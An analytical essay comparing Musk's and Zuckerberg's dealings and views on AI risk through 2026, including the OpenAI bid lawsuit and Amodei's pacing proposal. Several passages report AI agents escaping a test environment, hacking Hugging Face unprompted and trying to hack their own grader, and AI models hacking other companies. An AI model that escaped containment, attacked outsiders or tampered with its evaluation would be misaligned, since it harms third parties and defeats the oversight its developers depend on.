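Musk's approach to Zuckerberg became public that August, when Reuters reported that Musk had disclosed it under oath (Meenaktshi and Kalia, 2025, *Musk sought Zuckerberg help for OpenAI bid, court filing shows*). OpenAI told the court that Musk had discussed possible financing or investment with Zuckerberg, but that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta had signed the letter of intent. Meta confirmed that it "did not join Musk's bid" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg*). Meta resisted OpenAI's demand for its internal documents about the bid, and a magistrate judge ruled at the end of August that OpenAI would have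 to wait for evidence about Meta's part (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

OpenAI called the offer a "sham bid" meant to obstruct its fundraising. Musk's request to Zuckerberg could fit either a serious bid or a sham, since a serious buyer would want Meta's money and a famous partner would make a sham more convincing. Amelia Martella, a corporate law specialist at Fordham University, told Rogelberg that Musk might be right that turning OpenAI into a for-profit company is harmful and still want to control the successful AI companies himself.

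In April 2026 OpenAI went further and alleged that the two men had worked together against it. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described a coordinated effort by two of the world's richest and most powerful people, according to ArcaMax. The messages don't prove that they coordinated. In December Zuckerberg told Musk about a letter Meta had already sent, which suggests a shared interest but not that they planned the letter together.

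Musk's lawyers tried to keep the messages out of the trial. They called his personal relationships "tangential and prejudicial" and argued that OpenAI wanted to turn people against Musk by associating him with Zuckerberg (Rogelberg, 2026, *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*). OpenAI's lawyers used the messages anyway when Musk testified that April. They also questioned him about the bid. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, pointed out that for-profit investors had joined it, implying that Musk would have run OpenAI for profit too (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). This weakened Musk's complaint that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, but it didn't show what he thought of Meta's AI.

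The jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May after less than two hours. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. The verdict was not based on the purpose of his bid or on anything Zuckerberg had done.

### Meta's pay offers and xAI's recruits

By the summer of 2025, Meta was competing with OpenAI and xAI for researchers. Its Llama 4 models had received a lukewarm response that spring, and Zuckerberg was assembling a new superintelligence team. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was offering researchers up to $300 million over four years, in some cases with more than $100 million in the first year.

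In a 3 August post reproduced by LatestLY, Musk wrote that "many strong Meta engineers" had joined or were joining xAI "without the need for insane initial comp [compensation]". He said xAI's pay was still great but "not unsustainably high", and that the company rewarded people on merit. He also claimed that xAI had "vastly more market cap growth potential than Meta".

Musk's claim about recruits was broadly true. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* counts more than a dozen AI researchers and engineers who moved from Meta to xAI. But that month, Wayt found in *Elon Musk’s xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent* that xAI relied much more on Google, having hired at least 40 former Google employees since 2023, including 19 researchers and engineers in 2025 alone. Musk's claim about growth is less impressive than it sounds, because a young company can multiply its value more easily than one as large as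 Meta.

The post was mainly an advertisement for xAI. When Musk called Meta's engineers strong, he was also praising his own recruits, and he had no reason to tell applicants that xAI was hiring Meta's weaker staff. He criticized Zuckerberg's spending as excessive.

xAI had trouble keeping people as well. Two of its founding members left in 2025, and nearly all the others had gone by June 2026, when LeCun told CNBC that the company was "kind of a failure, frankly". In LeCun's view, Musk's treatment of his previous team had made it very difficult for him to hire top people, Gizmodo reported. LeCun now had a company of his own, AMI Labs, which had raised about $1 billion on the theory that large language models are a dead end. TNW pointed out that his criticism of xAI also served to promote this alternative.

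### Respect for Meta's work or a common opponent

Musk's remarks may have become friendlier because he came to respect Meta's work. The best evidence is his praise for Llama in 2024, when xAI was already competing with Meta and he had no obvious need to compliment its model. The reference to strong engineers is weaker evidence. DOGE also used Llama 2 to sort federal workers' replies to a resignation offer, which Rogelberg, citing Wired, took as a sign that Musk favoured Meta's models. But Llama 2 was free and about 18 months old by then, and Musk may have had no part in choosing it.

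The other explanation is that Musk's tone depended on whether Zuckerberg was a competitor or a useful ally against OpenAI. This fits his 2025 remarks better. In February, when he wanted a wealthy partner for his bid for OpenAI, he wrote to Zuckerberg warmly and did not mention Meta's AI. In August, long after the bid had failed, Meta was trying to outspend everyone for researchers, and Musk publicly mocked its pay offers. The explanation could also apply to "+1 for Zuck" in July 2024, which endorsed a complaint about closed developers such as OpenAI. It explains "Not bad" in April 2024 less well, because that came eight months before Zuckerberg told him that Meta was backing his lawsuit.

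Neither explanation accounts for Musk's insults to Pesenti and LeCun. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and did not start xAI until 2023, so he was not running a rival AI laboratory when he wrote "Facebook sucks". A simpler explanation is that both researchers had publicly insulted him first.

Musk could still be good-humoured towards Zuckerberg in July 2026, even though Meta had become a more direct competitor. Zuckerberg used X to announce Muse Spark 1.1, the first model for which Meta charged developers. It was his first post there in three years, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Meta新王牌模型爆冲性价比！小扎时隔三年重返X，马斯克火速隔空点评* (2026), and Musk replied with the single word "Jinx". Musk also boasted that the announcement had reached 12 million views "for free", as IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Announces New AI Model on X, Not Threads* (2026) reported. He was advertising X, and he gave no opinion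 of the model in either comment.

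## Whether AI is dangerous enough to slow down, from 2017 to 2026

Musk still warns that AI might destroy humanity, but he now runs a company that builds it. Zuckerberg now accepts that people could lose control of superintelligence but still opposes slowing down. They gave opposite answers again in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the leading AI companies to develop their most capable models more slowly.

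### Musk's pause letter and the founding of xAI

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused to pause. They also demanded that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" (quoted in Taylor, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*).

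Musk had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced xAI that July. He said at the launch that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build a safe AI himself. He argued that an AI whose main goal was to understand the universe would preserve humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. This is a weak safeguard, because an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as scientists do with laboratory mice.

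One objection is that Musk's conduct contradicts his warnings, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone should not add another competitor to the race. A six-month pause would also have given his new company time to catch up with OpenAI. The date of the company's registration makes it reasonable to suspect that he signed for that reason, but does not prove it.

Musk's best defence is the argument he made to the governors in 2017, that a company which holds back alone will be crushed. If so, he can consistently call for a rule that binds everyone and keep competing until there is one. It would be hypocritical to then oppose such a rule, but in August 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the largest models, probably including xAI's. Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Musk had also told Rishi Sunak in November 2023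 that regulation would be "annoying" for developers but that "having a referee is a good thing".

This defence explains why Musk keeps building AI, but not why he founded xAI. A new laboratory speeds up the race and makes an agreement harder to reach, so he also has to show that xAI would build AI more safely than its rivals. xAI's chatbot, Grok, weakened that case in July 2025 when it praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X.

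Musk remained worried in 2025. On Joe Rogan's podcast that February, he put the chance that AI would annihilate humanity at about 20 percent. But when he launched Grok 4 in July, he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility of a bad outcome, because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

By August 2026 Musk sounded even more fatalistic. SpaceX, which now owned xAI, had just bought Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools, for $60 billion. According to *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026), Musk told Cursor's staff in his first address to them that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that his company therefore had to build it before others did. The only account of the meeting comes from anonymous insiders who spoke to the news site The Information. Landymore objected that if nobody can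 control the technology, it makes no difference who builds it first.

That objection overlooks that a developer might still influence the goals an AI starts with, even if nobody can change them later, and that those goals could determine how the AI treats people. But Landymore found no sign that Musk had made this argument, and Grok's behaviour gives little reason to trust xAI to shape those goals.

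### Zuckerberg's view of the risk from 2024 to 2026

When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, Zuckerberg was asked about existential risk and said that nothing Meta or others were working on for the next year was "really in the ballpark of those types of risks", according to a summary of the interview by the bot autotldr (2024). His forecast was right. It was also more careful than his 2017 attack on "naysayers", because he now claimed only that the danger was not close. LeCun had made much the same argument in 2017.

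Zuckerberg made superintelligence Meta's stated goal in July 2025. In his letter that month, reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), he expected the rest of the decade to determine whether superintelligence would empower individuals or become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". He was worried about what people would use it for. A year later, he wrote that the "defining question of our age" was who would have access to superintelligence, in a July newspaper article quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

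Zuckerberg gave his full argument in his Meta essay of 10 August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He applied the same reasoning to hacking and business, arguing that people with equally capable AI would check one another, so the danger lay in a few people, companies or governments having much better AI than everyone else. He told Mike Allen in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others were discussing.

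The essay also addressed the danger Musk had described in 2017. Zuckerberg wrote that AI might gain so much power that it "at worst puts humanity in peril". He was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of improving the next ones. He suggested that a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity, and so overpower everyone else's AI combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers.

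He again proposed a balance of power, in which several laboratories reach self-improvement at about the same time and most computing power goes to agents that serve individual people. He also argued that people will not adopt agents they can't trust, so once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its users intend.

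Facebook is a counterexample to that last step. The Week's *Meta* (2026) quotes the journalist Russell Brandom, who thought Facebook's harmful effects were a central reason for public anxiety about AI. Billions of people adopted Facebook anyway, so wide adoption is poor evidence that a product serves its users' interests. An agent could also behave well while people can correct it and badly once they can't, and no amount of everyday use would reveal this.

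### Amodei's proposal and Musk's answer

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry and AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer. The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and, without being asked to, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They also tried to hack the system grading their work.

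The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
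3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but he was not asking anyone to stop training models. He committed Anthropic to the first step whether or not others followed.

About an hour after the essay appeared, Musk quoted it on X and wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

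Altman promised to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI, while Musk's three words did not commit his company to anything. President Trump rejected pacing within days, calling the premise a "sick conspiracy". On 17 September, Grech (2026) observed in *Dario Is Right* that Musk had not defended the proposal since.

Musk also stood to gain from a slowdown, because companies that are behind can catch up if the leaders slow down. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported him saying in July that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) reported him telling Cursor's staff in August that xAI had "fallen behind". But Meta was also behind and Zuckerberg refused, so a company's place in the race does not determine what its chief executive will say. Musk's answer also fits what he had been saying about AI since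 2017.

### Zuckerberg's refusal

Zuckerberg replied to the proposal on X on Tuesday 15 September, without naming Amodei or Anthropic. He wrote that each laboratory had a duty and good reason to go no faster than it safely could, and that it could do this on its own. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he named legal liability as one incentive. The other was demand, as he wrote that people won't want agents that "don't do what they ask" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026).

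He gave the example of Meta, which had delayed its personal agent, also called Muse, for several months to make it safe and secure before launching it earlier that month. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote. On 26 September, The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he still opposed an industry-wide slowdown but thought companies could pause over safety concerns.

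Amodei was worried about how fast companies train more capable models, and Meta could delay the agent without slowing its training. The delay does show that a company can put off a product even when doing so hurts the company.

Customers' preferences also protect customers better than they protect anyone else. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the July incident, and the agents that attacked it were still being tested, so no customer could have rejected them yet. Liability covers harm to outsiders, but only up to what a company can pay, and it is no use after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought commercial incentives worked against safety. He called a race for market share and investors' cash a recipe for the worst outcomes, though he did not trust Amodei to set the pace either.

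Zuckerberg's own essay supports Karpf on this point. He had written in August that any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement "will inherently fall behind", and that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. If he is right, a laboratory that slows down for safety gives its rivals a large advantage, which is why Amodei wanted them all to slow down together.

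He also wrote in the September post that "committing the significant majority of compute towards serving people", instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, was one of the best ways to develop AI safely. Meta would still devote enough to self-improvement to stay competitive, according to the August essay. That makes the promise less reassuring, because Zuckerberg's own example was a system that overtakes all others using a fraction of the world's computing power.

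Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that the laboratories should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if self-improving AI showed "any indication of harmful behavior". Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that AI models had already hacked other companies at least three times, and that one of those models was Meta's. Zuckerberg could answer that those models were not improving themselves, but he did not say what evidence would be enough for the laboratories to coordinate.

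Musk is not known to have replied publicly to Zuckerberg's post. Amodei continued without Meta's support, and in November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### What each man kept from 2017

Musk has kept most of his 2017 argument. He still thinks AI could destroy humanity and that companies won't slow down unless their competitors do. But he seems to have given up hope of keeping AI under control. He told the governors that early regulation could prevent a disaster, but if the account of the Cursor meeting is accurate, he now thinks regulation can at most postpone the loss of control. He might still support a slowdown to gain time to give AI better goals.

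Zuckerberg still believes that delay does harm, and he now gives more reasons. In 2017 he said safer cars and better diagnoses would save lives. In 2026 he still expected AI to speed up cures, but he also warned that delaying American models "even by a month" could let Chinese models get ahead. Altman accepted that slowing down had drawbacks, but answered that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Zuckerberg also still prefers to deal with harms as they appear, an approach Musk objected to in 2017 because the first one might leave no chance to respond. On biological weapons, for example, Zuckerberg wrote that society should adjust its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge".

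Zuckerberg now accepts a danger he once dismissed. In 2017 he said he didn't understand the doomsday scenarios and spoke of AI as a tool that people might misuse. He now describes a system that directs its own goals and could become more powerful than everyone else combined. He still complains that AI developers' talk is "so filled with doom", but he expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years, so he can no longer say it is too distant to worry about.

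Musk and Zuckerberg still disagree about whether competing AIs would keep one another in check. The July incident is some evidence against Zuckerberg's view that they would. Amodei described OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group, so having many agents did not produce a balance of power. But those agents all came from one company, and Zuckerberg wants agents from several laboratories, with different goals. Nobody has tested whether such agents would restrain one another or cooperate against people.

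The essay that Musk endorsed weakens the case for his earlier warnings. Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. His reasoning applies even more to 2017, when LeCun said much the same. But Musk had asked the governors for a regulator as well as caution, and one founded in 2017 would have had nine years to learn how to inspect an AI laboratory by the time Amodei asked for inspectors.
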